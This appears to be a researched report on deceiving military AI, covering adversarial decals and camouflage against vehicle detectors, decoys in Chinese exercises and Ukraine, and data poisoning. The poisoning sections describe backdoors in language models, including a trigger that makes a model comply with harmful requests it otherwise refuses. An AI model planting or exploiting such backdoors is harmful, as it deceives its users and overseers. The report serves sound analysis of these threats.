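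Against four detectors, the designed decals succeeded in 3 to 7 percent of cases and the ordinary decal in 1 to 5 percent. The designed decals' net effect, after subtracting that of the ordinary decal, was at most 2.6 percentage points on any detector. The ordinary decal alone accounted for between about a third and nine-tenths of the apparent success, depending on the detector. FCOS, one of the four, lost 5.3 percent of vehicles to one designed decal and 4.9 percent to the ordinary one. If the effect comes from partly covering a vehicle, an enemy can produce it without any knowledge of the model, and the tyres that Russian crews have laid on parked aircraft may be an example.

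These results look much weaker than those of Du and colleagues. Lack of access to the model does not explain the difference, because Shrestha and colleagues had full knowledge of one of the four detectors and the net effect on it was still only about 0.02. Part of the difference comes from the measures, since a score can fall a long way without crossing the threshold. Shrestha and colleagues also set a harder task, because their decals had to resemble ordinary cargo markings, use colours they had measured from a real printer, and work on unfamiliar vehicles from many heights and angles.

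A further experiment shows how much less effective a pattern is when it must work on more than one image. The experiment used a segmentation model, which outlines a vehicle pixel by pixel instead of drawing a box around it. A printable decal designed for one particular image made the model miss 26 percent of the vehicle's pixels outside the decal. A decal designed to work on every vehicle made it miss only 3 percent. Pictures of vanishing vehicles are therefore weak evidence of what a pattern would do in a real operation, unless the same pattern also works in other pictures.

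Segmentation models were more vulnerable overall, with net effects ranging from about 0.01 to 0.6. The model at the top of that range had found only 27 percent of the vehicles before any attack. Against another segmentation model, in images taken from almost directly overhead, the attack succeeded in 69 percent of cases from below 30 metres and in under 4 percent from above 50 metres. Similarly, RAND found that its printed patterns stopped working as the drone climbed.

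Shrestha and colleagues then printed a decal, put it on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them with and without it. They scaled the distances so that the models looked as real vehicles would from a drone. In 21 pairs of photographs within the simulated range of heights, the detector found the vehicle every time, so there was no evidence in this test that the attack transferred from simulation to print.

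Zero successes in 21 attempts does not mean that the true rate is zero. The usual way to set an upper limit is to ask how high the rate could be before such a run of failures became very unlikely:

**upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/21) = 0.133**

At any higher rate, 21 straight failures would happen less than 5 percent of the time. The simulation predicted a success rate of 0.121 from near-overhead views, which is below the limit and would produce 21 straight failures about 7 percent of the time. The real uncertainty is larger because the 21 pairs came from only seven camera positions, so they were not independent trials. The decal did hide a vehicle in one photograph, but the researchers excluded it from the calculation because it was taken from closer than the simulated range. They estimate that settling the question would take around a hundred usable pairs. Even then, the result might not apply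 to full-size vehicles outdoors, which reflect light differently from a toy truck under a lamp.

### What has changed since RAND's study

In 2022, Zhang and colleagues concluded that attacks designed to hide objects posed less risk to the Pentagon than academic research implied. Their main reasons were that an attacker needs to know a lot about the model and that the pattern is hard to deliver in the real world. They also advised the Pentagon to find out how much a leak of information about its models would help an attacker, and to combine several kinds of sensor.

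The team published its printed-patch tests separately the same year, in a paper led by Gavin Hartnett. Shrestha and colleagues cite that paper and Woo and Lee's as two independent studies that agree with their own null result, but this overstates the support. Hartnett and all four coauthors also wrote the RAND report, and Woo and Lee's outdoor numbers come from Du and colleagues, who concluded that patches were a realistic threat.

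Newer work has weakened RAND's first reason more than its second. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (Fang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that recolours the whole vehicle instead of adding a patch. An image generator repaints the vehicle to match its surroundings, or something common in that kind of scene, and to lower a detector's confidence. The US Army Research Laboratory funded the work and employs two of the researchers.

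Fang and colleagues designed their camouflage against one detector and then tested it on others. On aerial images, it reduced the average precision of one of these, YOLOv8, from 95 to 19 percent. They also asked language models that accept images whether the pictures contained a vehicle, and the share of correct answers fell from 96 to 11 percent. The models they cite, Moondream and InternVL3, date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better. Still, the result suggests that an attacker may not need the target's own model, and that checking the picture with a second AI tool may not catch the error.

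Some of the patterns' effect on detectors is ordinary camouflage. When Fang and colleagues repainted aerial vehicles without trying to mislead a detector, average precision fell from 98 to 92 percent in one setting and from 98 to 53 percent in another. When they added the attack, it fell to 18 and 11 percent, respectively.

Almost all of these tests used edited digital images, and the physical test was small. The researchers projected 15 camouflaged images onto 3D-printed models in a nearly dark room, and by their criterion the detector missed every one. But they counted a vehicle as detected only if its score passed 0.948 for aerial scenes or 0.806 for ground-level ones. The aerial scores fell far below that, but some ground-level vehicles scored as high as 0.7, and a detector with a threshold of 0.5 could have reported them. A projector can also give each model its own pattern for each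 scene, whereas a real vehicle's paint stays the same from scene to scene.

### Whether people notice the patterns

Many adversarial patches look like garish abstract prints, so an analyst who opens the video may realise that someone is trying to hide a truck from the software. Designers have therefore tried to make patterns that look ordinary. In 2023 work cited by Shrestha and colleagues, Binyue Deng and colleagues constrained an aerial patch to look like rust so that it would pass for weathering.

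*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), by researchers at the Fraunhofer institute IOSB in Germany, presents patterns of angular patches that resemble existing military splinter camouflage. The researchers fix the colours in advance and let the program change only the positions of the patches. They then compare each design with a random splinter pattern in the same colours, which separates the effect of the design from the effect of wearing any camouflage.

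With one dark set of colours, average precision in detecting computer-generated people was 0.70 when they wore random patterns and 0.26 when they wore designed ones. The designed patterns also lowered precision on newer detectors that the designers had not used, by 0.37 on average but by only 0.18 on one large model. The same kind of pattern lowered precision by only 0.02 to 0.06 when placed as a simple patch on people in ordinary photographs. Using a different set of colours removed nearly all of the effect. Fading, mud or evening light might do the same to real cloth, but the experiments were entirely digital and nobody has tested this.

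None of these studies measured whether observers notice the pattern. Fang and colleagues came closest. They showed people three edited versions of a picture and asked which vehicle best matched a reference area. Participants chose the new method in 53 percent of cases when it copied the immediate surroundings and in 85 percent when it copied a common feature of the scene. In a second study, they compared the full method with weakened versions of itself and asked which version looked most natural. Participants chose the full method 71 percent of the time for aerial images and 95 percent of the time for ground-level ones.

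These answers only compare the edits with one another, so the car judged most natural of the three may still look odd. The instructions for the first study also marked the vehicle's position with a box, so participants never had to find it. The Fraunhofer paper says early on that human factors still need controlled studies. Its conclusion nevertheless says that a human observer cannot distinguish the patterns from ordinary ones, which its experiments did not test.

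A proper test would show trained analysts aerial images, some of treated vehicles and some of ordinary ones, without telling them about the patterns. It would record how often and how quickly they found each vehicle, and whether they reported anything strange. Until someone runs such a test, the claim that a pattern deceives the detector while looking normal to its operator rests mostly on the designers' impressions.

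### Whether adversarial images can sway people

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested whether images designed to mislead a model also influence people. They altered photographs to mislead several models at once, flashed each picture for less than a tenth of a second, and asked people to choose between two answers, such as snake or spider. People made more mistakes on the altered pictures than on the originals. They also made more mistakes than when the same alteration was added upside down, so the errors did not come only from added noise.

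In *Humans Can Decipher Adversarial Images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) gave people time to look at images, some of which resembled television static or abstract texture, and asked them to guess how a machine had labelled each one. Over eight experiments, people picked the machine's label more often than chance. This suggests that an analyst who sees a strange label may sometimes be able to work out what in the picture caused it.

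Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed the data and ran five experiments of their own, and disputed the strength of this result in *What Do Adversarial Images Tell Us about Human Vision?* Agreement between people and machines was much weaker and more variable than reported, and it depended on which images the researchers chose and which alternative labels they offered. For some kinds of adversarial image there was no agreement at all. An analyst at work does not get a short list containing the machine's answer, so their results are probably closer to what would happen on the job.

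In *Subtle Adversarial Image Manipulations Influence Both Human and Machine Perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) removed the time limit that Elsayed and colleagues had imposed. They showed people two altered versions of the same photograph and asked, for instance, which looked more like a cat, though the photograph might contain no cat. People chose the version altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than two brightness levels out of 256. But participants had to pick one of the two images, and the alterations shifted their choices only slightly. They did not come to believe they were looking at a cat, so the study gives little reason to expect that such alterations would make an analyst mistake a tank for a bus.

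Small changes to an image can affect people much more when they are designed against a model that is harder to fool. In *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs* (2023), Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo compared small alterations designed against ordinary models with equally small ones designed against models trained to resist attack. Those designed against ordinary models barely affected what people reported seeing, while the others often changed it and could steer people towards a category the researchers had picked in advance. The researchers edited digital photographs, and nobody has shown the same effect with paint on a vehicle. If the effect does carry over, training a detector to resist attack would remove many of the patterns that mislead only the machine, but some of the remaining patterns would also mislead the analyst.

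## Decoys and false signatures in Chinese exercises and in Ukraine

Unlike a pattern that hides a vehicle, a decoy does not have to mislead a detector in every frame of video. Both armies in Ukraine use decoys, and China's military trains with them against AI-assisted targeting. There is fairly good evidence that decoys mislead people. The evidence that they mislead AI tools in the field is much weaker, as even one decoy manufacturer concedes.

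### How a decoy works on different sensors

An object's signature is whatever it reflects or emits that a sensor can detect, and each kind of sensor detects something different. To fool an ordinary camera, a decoy needs the right outline, colour and shadow, which inflated fabric or painted wood can supply. A thermal camera measures heat, so a convincing dummy tank needs its own heat source. A real tank that has just been driving has a hot engine, and its thick steel cools slowly after dark, whereas thin fabric cools within minutes. Radar measures an echo whose strength depends on shape and material as well as size, so a small reflector that sends the wave straight back can look as large as a truck. A radio direction finder detects only transmissions, so a cheap transmitter can imitate a headquarters.

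Singer and Graham found that Chinese companies sell decoys for most of these sensors. JX Gauss advertises full-scale inflatable copies of radar vehicles with remote-controlled moving parts. Yangzhou Spark offers radar reflectors and signature simulators, and Chengdu M&S Electronics lists equipment that generates false radar targets.

An enemy rarely relies on one sensor. The U.S. Army's *Like Moths to a False Flame* describes how Russian and Chinese doctrine targets command posts. Mobile listening units locate the post by its radio signals, a drone confirms the location, and artillery fires before the commanders can react. A transmitter alone would start this sequence, but the drone would find an empty field, so the deceiver also needs a visible decoy to draw the artillery fire.

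How many sensors a decoy must satisfy depends on the enemy's rule for firing. Suppose a decoy has an 80 percent chance of passing as real on an ordinary camera, 60 percent on a thermal camera, 90 percent on radar and 70 percent on radio, and that these chances are independent. If the enemy fires only when all four agree, the decoy works 30 percent of the time:

**0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.30**

If any one of the four is enough, the decoy works more than 99 percent of the time. The figures are invented, but they show why a hurried enemy is easier to deceive. Staff who are short of time skip checks, and each skipped check makes the decoy more likely to work.

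People and detectors also rely on different evidence. Most detectors score one image at a time, so a plywood gun with the right outline can get a high score in every frame. An analyst who has watched the same gun for a week may notice that nobody has brought it ammunition and that no tracks lead up to it. But the analyst's knowledge can also mislead. If shells have come from a wood, an analyst has good reason to believe that a gun-like shape at its edge is real, while a detector without that information may give a crude dummy a low score.

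### China's counter-AI doctrine

Writers in China's military press discussed deceiving machines well before the current wave of articles. Xu Zhengzhong and Shi Wenli (2021) predicted in *警惕作战筹划中的“数据风险”* (roughly, "Beware of data risks in operational planning"), published in the army newspaper PLA Daily, that data deception would spread from people to machines. They warned that an enemy could shift its forces, display false targets and simulate deployments to produce large amounts of useless or outdated data. They expected this data to make intelligent weapons behave unintelligently and lead headquarters to make wrong decisions. They also advised Chinese commanders to create bad data of their own to hide their intentions.

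Their main historical example is the battle of Maling, in the fourth century BCE. The general Sun Bin had his army light 100,000 cooking fires on its first day in enemy territory, 50,000 on the second and 30,000 on the third. His opponent, Pang Juan, concluded that more than half the army had deserted. He pursued it and died in an ambush. The fires were real, and a drone with a thermal camera would have counted them correctly. Xu and Shi fault Pang Juan for relying on a single number without checking men, horses, provisions and footprints, which is an argument for combining several sensors.

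By 2025 PLA Daily was describing a full doctrine of "counter-AI warfare". Singer and Graham summarise an article from that May which divides such warfare into operations against data, algorithms and computing power, and recommends attacking all three at once.

Operations against data, including most decoys, change what the enemy's sensors record or what its models learn from. They may feed in junk or corrupted examples, or use coatings and emitters to give one vehicle the radar, heat and visual signature of another. Some proposed devices imitate the vibration of a particular engine.

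Operations against algorithms exploit the way a model turns its input into an answer, as the optimised patterns that mislead image detectors do. *The Risk and Opportunity of Adversarial Example in Military Field* (Chen, 2022), a paper from the Chinese Aeronautical Establishment, argues that such inputs could delay or break an opponent's kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. The PLA Daily article also proposes interfering with a model's reward, the score that a system trained by trial and error learns to increase, so that the model spends time on fruitless searches.

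Operations against computing power aim to leave the enemy's tools too little capacity to keep up. Missiles or hackers can attack data centres and the links to them, and electronic noise can tie up the processors that remain. Decoys also use up capacity, since software has to process every false contact, even the ones it rejects.

This list of methods gives no measure of how well any of them works. An article in an army newspaper is also not an order, and what is known in English about the 2025 articles comes mainly through Singer and Graham. They do report that in August 2023 a Chinese air force drone regiment added "real and fake targets" to its drills, so that its pilots had to tell them apart. A Chinese study from 2024 worked on how an unmanned submarine could ignore acoustic decoys while attacking a ship. The Chinese military evidently expects its enemies to use decoys as well, and has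 begun training officers to overrule their own AI tools.

### The Zhurihe exercise

Zhurihe, in Inner Mongolia, is China's largest training base. *China Expanding Joint Forces Training Centers and OPFOR* (2026), a paper from T2COM, the US Army's training command, calls it the direct counterpart of the American National Training Center. TWZ's *When you get killed in a Chinese wargame* explains that a permanent unit known as the Blue Force plays the enemy there. The Red Force represents the Chinese side.

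In the exercise that Singer and Graham describe, Blue opened fire at night on Red's artillery. The attack seemed to be working, as smoke rose from one battery after another. Blue then began to move its guns to avoid return fire. Exercise control stopped the action and announced that Blue had already lost more than half of its fire units. Red's commander explained afterwards that many of the targets had been decoy guns. Red had also deployed what the commander called "professional stand-ins", which imitated the signatures of units and troops. Blue's sensors and AI-assisted targeting had misidentified these as real.

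The decoys did much more than waste Blue's shells. Guns give away their position when they fire, because radar can track a shell back to its origin and microphones can locate the sound. Each shot at a decoy therefore helped Red find a real Blue gun. The deception also meets the test in American doctrine, since Blue's commander took a specific action that helped Red.

The AI's contribution is much harder to determine. The story comes entirely from Singer and Graham's secondary account, which omits the date, the number of decoys, any description of the targeting software, and whether a person approved the targets. A commander without AI might have fired at the same decoys in the dark. To find out, the Chinese military would have had to repeat the exercise with the same decoys but without Blue's software. Exercise control, not live shells, also determined the losses, and the story makes the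 Red commander, who told part of it, look good.

### Dummies and false radio calls in Ukraine

The best-documented deception in the Ukrainian cases did not target an AI system. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, recalls working in a command post at Pokrovsk, in eastern Ukraine, on the night of January 5, 2025. His side planned to occupy a trench in the nearby village of Kotlyne the next day but did not know who held it. They knew that Russian forces were listening to their radio, so Maurin pretended to be in the trench and called the command post for help.

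Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed three figures coming out of a bunker, one of them unarmed and apparently a prisoner. They began checking the trench. Maurin concluded that the Russians had intercepted the call and sent the soldiers to investigate, which meant that Russia held the position. The timing makes it unlikely that they were just starting a routine patrol. In later fighting, his unit pretended to hold some positions while it evacuated survivors from others.

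From this experience, Maurin draws the much broader conclusion that deception should now target the enemy's whole automated chain of sensing, classification and decision, as well as the commander, whereas American doctrine treats the enemy's sensors as a way to reach the commander. But he observed people reacting to a false call, and he describes the effect on automated classifiers as "my proposal, not an observed result". He adds that not every targeting chain is automated. His caveat is more credible because he founded Fog Defence, a company that develops decoys imitating tactical signatures, and so has a commercial reason to claim more. The other Ukrainian cases give little reason to drop the caveat.

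In December 2024, Ukrainian drones dropped loudspeakers behind Russian lines at Lyptsi, near Kharkiv. The speakers played recorded Ukrainian voices so that Russian soldiers who heard them would think Ukrainian soldiers were there. Dozens of armed and mine-clearing ground robots, supported by drones, then attacked somewhere else and took a section of trench, according to *The Future of Deception in War* (Ryan and Singer, 2025). An assault by robots alone was itself a surprise, so the attack's success doesn't show how much the voices helped.

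War on the Rocks describes footage from early in the war in which Russian tanks shelled a Ukrainian trench south of Kharkiv where mannequins stood in place of soldiers. The shells hit the mannequins' positions, and the mannequins were presumably meant to deceive the tank crews. However, tanks assaulting a trench often shell it whether or not their crews can see anyone inside, so the footage doesn't establish that the mannequins deceived them.

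Miller (2026) reported on November 9, in *Russia ‘uses dummy soldiers’ to fool Ukrainian drones*, that Russia has since used mannequins too. The headline identifies Ukrainian drones as the target, but the summary warns that "Russian AI systems" could mistake a mannequin for a soldier, which may be an editing mistake. The summary describes only a possible error, so it is not evidence that any AI system was fooled.

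Other Russian decoys are plainly meant to fool people. On December 2, 2026, Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance (Video)* relayed an account from Ukraine's 42nd Brigade, whose drone operators had found a dummy Kozerog mobile launcher. Oleksii Falin, the brigade's spokesperson, said Russian units leave such dummies in view near real firing positions. After Russian artillery fires, Ukrainian operators search for the weapon and may find the dummy first.

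In another case Falin described, Russian troops made a damaged tank look like the one that had been firing at Ukrainian positions. The working tank was in a much better camouflaged shelter nearby. The visible wreck protected the hidden tank, which combines the two halves of deception that Bell and Whaley identified. The deception also depends on operators having less reason to keep looking once they have found a plausible source of the fire. A detector that scans every frame would not stop at the first tank, but it would still miss the second if the camouflage was good enough.

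The brigade knew about both deceptions because it had seen through them. More generally, published cases from the war cannot show how often decoys succeed, because the side that uncovers a decoy has a reason to publish the video, while the side whose decoy is still working has a strong reason to keep quiet.

The tyres that Russian crews laid on parked bombers are closer to evidence about AI. In 2024 Schuyler Moore, then the chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that many computer vision models have difficulty recognising an aircraft with tyres on its wings. A person looking at the same picture sees an aircraft covered in tyres. Moore gave no test figures, though, and she was describing the tyres' effect rather than the crews' reason for putting them there. Other observers thought the tyres were meant to protect the aircraft from small drones.

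### Decoy drones and the cost of interceptors

The largest deception effort in the war is in the air. Since 2024, Russia has launched unarmed drones alongside armed Shahed and Geran drones, as Maurin describes. The Gerbera is made of foam and the Parodiya of wood, so both would normally return a weak radar echo. Each carries a Luneburg lens, a layered ball that focuses incoming radar waves and sends them back towards their source. The decoy's echo then resembles an armed drone's closely enough for air defences to treat it as a threat.

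Here the sensor itself receives a misleading signal, so a radar operator and a classifier that both depend on the echo will make the same mistake. An attack designed specifically against AI would add nothing. A camera could still reveal the difference if it got close to the drone in time.

Maurin cites media reports that decoys made up 50 percent of the swarms. He links to a report by the Ukrainian news agency Ukrinform that gives 40 percent and attributes the figure to Yurii Ihnat of Ukraine's air force. The share probably varies from one attack to another.

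A decoy costs less than $10,000, while a Western surface-to-air missile costs several hundred thousand to several million dollars. If Ukraine fires a $500,000 missile at a $10,000 decoy, it spends 50 times as much as Russia did. Maurin calls a decoy profitable when the enemy spends more to engage it than the deceiver spent on it, or when it gives the deceiver more freedom to act.

Such a decoy can be profitable even when the defender knows that half the drones are unarmed. If the crew cannot tell which half, and money is the only concern, firing makes sense when

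**share of drones that are armed × damage an armed drone would do > cost of the interceptor**

If half the drones are armed and a missile costs $1 million, firing is worthwhile when an armed drone would do more than $2 million in damage. Protecting a large power transformer or an occupied apartment block easily justifies the shot. Air defence crews may therefore reason correctly and still use up their missiles on foam decoys. In American doctrine, this is ambiguity-increasing deception, because the crews need not believe anything false about the attack as a whole.

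Ukraine's main response has been to make interception cheaper. The Sting, an interceptor drone made by the Ukrainian company Wild Hornets, costs $2,500, a quarter of the decoy's upper price. By the same formula, it is worth launching against any drone that might do more than $5,000 in damage, so a crew can attack everything. Decoys still take up crews' time and distract them from armed drones, but stopping them uses less of the budget. Ukraine also builds its own long-range decoy, the Spectr, to exhaust Russian air defences.

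### How a decoy loses its value

Decoys work best when they are new. Maurin expects a false signature to have a "window of first exposure", after which a system trained on confirmed examples will recognise it as fake. The enemy first has to learn which of its targets were false, for instance by collecting wreckage or noticing that a "tank" did not burn when a missile hit it. Developers then label these examples as decoys and add them to the training data. The retrained model can tell decoys from real vehicles by any difference the sensor records, such as a seam in the fabric or an evenly warm engine.

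In a hypothetical example, a detector finds 50 real launchers and 50 dummies and reports all 100 as launchers. After retraining, it correctly rejects 40 of the dummies but also rejects 5 real launchers. The operator now sees 45 real launchers and 10 dummies, so the share of false targets has fallen from 50 to 18 percent, but 5 real launchers are missing. An enemy who knows about the retraining could cause the detector to miss more by making real launchers look like its old dummies, perhaps with the same visible seam. An operator who has grown tired of dummies might also reject these real launchers.

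Retraining also helps only if the sensor records a difference. If the echo from a Gerbera matches that of an armed drone, a model can't learn to separate them by echo strength, however many examples it is trained on. It would need other information, such as flight behaviour, engine noise or a camera image. A decoy that imitates the physical signal well should therefore stay effective longer than one that exploits a quirk of a particular model.

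The deceiver can keep a decoy effective for longer by changing its appearance often, preventing the enemy from inspecting the wreckage, or saving a new design for an important operation. Whether decoys can change faster than models can learn is an open question. Maurin suggests that even a decoy the enemy eventually rejects might use up analysts' attention or a classifier's capacity, but he calls this a hypothesis too. No public data from Ukraine show how long a decoy typically works before software or people learn to recognise it.

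### The US Army's plans

Trevithick (2026) reported in *Drones Are Creating New Opportunities For The U.S. Army* that in October 2026 the US Army was making deception a primary task for drones and ground robots in its new concept of operations. Robots suit this task because they can carry a transmitter or a reflector and move the way a real unit would, and the army loses no soldiers if the enemy attacks the decoy. The loudspeakers at Lyptsi were a simple version of the idea. The American plan has no published results yet against a capable opponent.

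The plan follows several calls for more deception. CSIS's *Why the Army Needs Deception Groups* proposes reviving the "ghost armies" of the Second World War as units that would support large ground operations, because cheap drones and missile salvos will threaten American troops wherever they fight. An article in Small Wars Journal focuses on the smallest units and argues that troops who only try to hide will keep lagging behind the enemy's sensors, so they need deception for when hiding fails.

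These proposals put responsibility for deception at different levels. A small unit can improvise a false radio call with equipment it already has, as Maurin did, but American doctrine requires central planning and strict secrecy so that separate deceptions do not contradict each other. Ryan and Singer note that Chinese doctrine makes commanders personally responsible for creating deception plans, while Western armies leave them to specialist staff. Maurin would link deception at every level in a single system, from a section of a few soldiers to a corps of tens of thousands. The corps would have to tell its platoons enough to keep their stories consistent. Otherwise, a platoon might fake a radio call from the wood where the corps has hidden its guns. But each additional person who knows the plan makes a leak more likely.

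## Poisoned training data and hidden triggers

When developers retrain a detector on captured decoys, the enemy who built the decoys has supplied some of the training data. An enemy who expects this can design decoys to make the detector learn something false. This is a form of data poisoning, which means deliberately corrupting a model's training data. Patches and ordinary decoys mislead a finished model only while they are in view, but poisoned data creates a fault during training that may last as long as the model is in use.

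### Where an adversary could reach the data

The training data for a military vehicle detector can come from several sources. Developers may start with a general image model that another organisation trained on public pictures, then train it further on an armed force's own footage. They pay people to mark the objects in each image, and after deployment they add new examples from the field.

Different people can interfere with each source of training data. Anyone can post a picture online, and a labeller can enter a wrong label. The armed force controls its own recordings, but when its drone flies over enemy territory, the enemy decides what is there to film.

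Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a study for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, argues that an attacker often does not have to break into a protected system, because it may be enough to leave corrupted material where developers will later collect it. Unlike propaganda, which has to reach the person it is meant to persuade, poisoned data may mislead an analyst through a tool without the analyst ever seeing the original falsehood.

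US Army lawyer Aaron Conti writes in *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (Articles of War, 2025) that the American armed forces are particularly exposed because they rely on open-source, commercial and foreign datasets. General-purpose models also bring civilian data into military work. *Mind the Gap* (2024) warns that existing policies do not stop personal information from contributing to AI tools for surveillance and targeting.

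Armed forces can make access harder by recording where each training example came from. Defense One (2025) reports that recent Chinese military guidance sets rules for how units collect, label and track data from start to finish. Such records would help investigators trace a batch of false labels to the person who entered them. They would be less useful against a staged scene, because the footage and its label would both be genuine.

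### What the model learns

The simplest poison is a false label. If someone marks tanks as trucks in enough training images, the model learns to classify tanks as trucks. *Negative, suppression is VOID* (Strom, 2021), a thesis by a US Marine Corps officer, cites a 2012 experiment in which a single malicious example made a simple classifier mislabel test data indiscriminately. Strom points out that early experiments of this kind did not require the poison to get past a human labeller. Anyone who checks the images against their labels can see that a tank has been marked as a truck.

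Correctly labelled examples can also mislead a model. If an attacker arranges for every training picture of a missile launcher to include a water tower, the model can learn to treat the tower as evidence of a launcher, as with pale sand and trucks, and may miss a launcher parked in a wood. Attackers can also make changes to correctly labelled pictures that are too slight for a person to notice. Strom describes a 2018 study in which such changes made the trained model misclassify specific images the researchers had chosen in advance.

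A backdoor is a learned fault that stays hidden until a trigger, such as a painted symbol or a phrase, appears in the input. The model learns to connect the trigger with a wrong answer from the poisoned examples, and learns its normal task from the rest of the data. An attacker can create a backdoor with either false or correct labels. False labels that aren't tied to a trigger tend to cause mistakes from the first day of use, but a backdoor may have no visible effect for years. Hershkovitz calls this dormant poisoning and warns that an adversary could put it in place long before a crisis.

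### Why the records and the test results can look normal

A reviewer can check every record in a poisoned dataset and find nothing wrong. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained language models on requests for the name of a bird. The training answers gave a user called Michael outdated American bird names from an 1838 book, and gave everyone else names from the same book that are still current. One trained model then answered Michael's general questions like a 19th-century person 72 percent of the time, but rarely did so for other users. The true share may be lower, because the researchers found that the language model judging the answers was lenient.

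Every answer in the training data was a genuine bird name. A link between the user's name and the age of the bird's name poisoned the data, and nobody could find it by checking one record at a time.

Ordinary tests can miss a backdoor too. In this invented example, an army tests a vehicle classifier on 2,000 randomly chosen images. It labels 1,940 correctly, which is 97 percent, and the army accepts it. The testers do not know that the classifier labels any vehicle with a certain marking as a bus. If one vehicle in 10,000 carries the marking, the chance that the test includes at least one of them is

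**1 − (1 − 0.0001)^2,000 = 0.18**

So about four tests out of five include no marked vehicle. If a test does include one, the classifier makes one extra mistake and its score falls from 97 to 96.95 percent. The testers then have 61 errors to look at and no particular reason to suspect the marking in one of them. They would need about 30,000 images for a 95 percent chance of including even one marked vehicle. If the attacker invented the marking and has not yet painted it on anything, no number of ordinary images would reveal it.

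The army then uses the classifier for a year. Operators find that it is right 97 times out of 100 and sensibly come to rely on it. One night the enemy paints the marking on 20 launchers and moves them, and the classifier gets all 20 wrong. Suppose an operator defers to the classifier in 70 percent of cases and would personally be wrong in 20 percent. By the earlier formula for team error, the two together are normally wrong in about 8 percent of cases:

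**0.7 × 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.081**

For the marked launchers, the figure is 76 percent:

**0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.76**

The test result was accurate for vehicles picked at random, but it didn't apply to these, which the enemy had chosen. Some programmes search directly for backdoors instead of sampling ordinary images, although Hershkovitz considers detection weak relative to the size of the problem.

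### How much poison is needed

Researchers used to measure poison as a share of the training data, such as 0.1 percent. On that view, larger models should be safer because they train on more text, and an attacker would have to corrupt more of it.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the numerical settings that training adjusts. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to make the models write gibberish after a trigger phrase. This backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 in models of every size, although the largest had learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

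For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text. The older assumption of 0.1 percent would have meant about 155,000 documents of the same length.

The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, further training that adapts a finished model to a task. They taught a model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger accompanied them. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the backdoor worked, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Without the trigger, the model still refused harmful requests and did about as well on standard tests as a model trained without the poisoned examples.

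Attackers also seem able to alter public text that models train on. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that someone could manipulate up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's text, or about 0.27 percent of one widely used training collection. That is roughly 1,700 times the share that 250 documents made up in the 13-billion-parameter model's training text.

A backdoor that produces gibberish has limited use for deception, though, because an analyst would notice it at once. A deceiver would want a plausible wrong answer on one subject, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complicated behaviour requires more poisoned data. They also did not test whether their backdoors survive the training that turns a raw language model into a helpful and safe assistant. In a separate experiment, a backdoor that switched a model's output from English to German slowly weakened as the researchers continued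 training the model on clean text.

### Why clean data can strengthen a poison

Clarke and colleagues found that adding clean data to poisoned training data sometimes strengthens the poison instead of diluting it. They told the language model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The 5,000 lists it produced contained no German words. The researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on these lists, and it never answered in German, even when the question mentioned Michael. They then repeated the fine-tuning with 100,000 more lists, which the model had written for other users without the German instruction. This time the copy answered in German 72 percent of the time when the question mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps produced no German, so the extra training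 does not explain the result.

In the researchers' explanation, Michael's name and the number task always occur together in the poisoned lists, so training could connect German with either one. It favours the task because the task makes up far more of each example than the name does. An ordinary conversation contains no number task, so no German appears. The clean lists contain the same task without the influence of the German instruction, which leaves Michael's name as the best remaining cue for German.

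They put this into a simple formula:

**L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × n))**

Here L is the share of the hidden behaviour that appears with the trigger, p is the number of poisoned examples and n is the number of clean ones. The value q, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constant a measures how hard it is for training to connect the behaviour with the task, and c measures how hard it is to connect it with the trigger.

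The researchers illustrate the formula with a = 50 and c = 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is 0.03. With 100,000 closely matching clean examples added, it rises to 0.76. That is close to the measured 72 percent, but they chose the constants for illustration, so the match does not confirm the theory. Under the formula, unrelated clean data (q = 0) should leave L at 0.03. It is a better sign for the theory that the German answers did disappear when the researchers replaced the clean number lists with general instructions.

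This seems to conflict with Souly and colleagues, who found that the amount of clean data hardly mattered. The two results may be compatible, because under the formula, adding clean examples makes little difference once they are plentiful. Going from 100,000 to a million raises L only from 0.76 to 0.77, and the models Souly and colleagues trained always had plenty of clean text. The two studies differ in many other ways, however, so this is only a possible explanation.

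Clarke and colleagues also tested a small image classifier that reads handwritten digits. They put a white patch in the corner of 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all "7". The patch also made the classifier read 9.8 percent of images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7, although the researchers had never poisoned those digits. After they added 9,000 clean images of the digits 0 to 4, the figure rose to 60.5 percent, while the classifier misread at most 0.3 percent of images without the patch. Adding the same number of clean images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered the figure to 6.2 percent.

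The patch almost always changed the reading of the digits 0 to 4, with or without the clean images, so the clean data spread an existing backdoor to new digits. The researchers, however, describe this as a backdoor that the classifier learns only once they add clean data. For a vehicle classifier, the equivalent would be a marking that the attacker taught it on trucks and that also worked on tanks after the developer added clean pictures. A developer who tested a suspicious batch of pictures by training on it alone could underestimate the danger.

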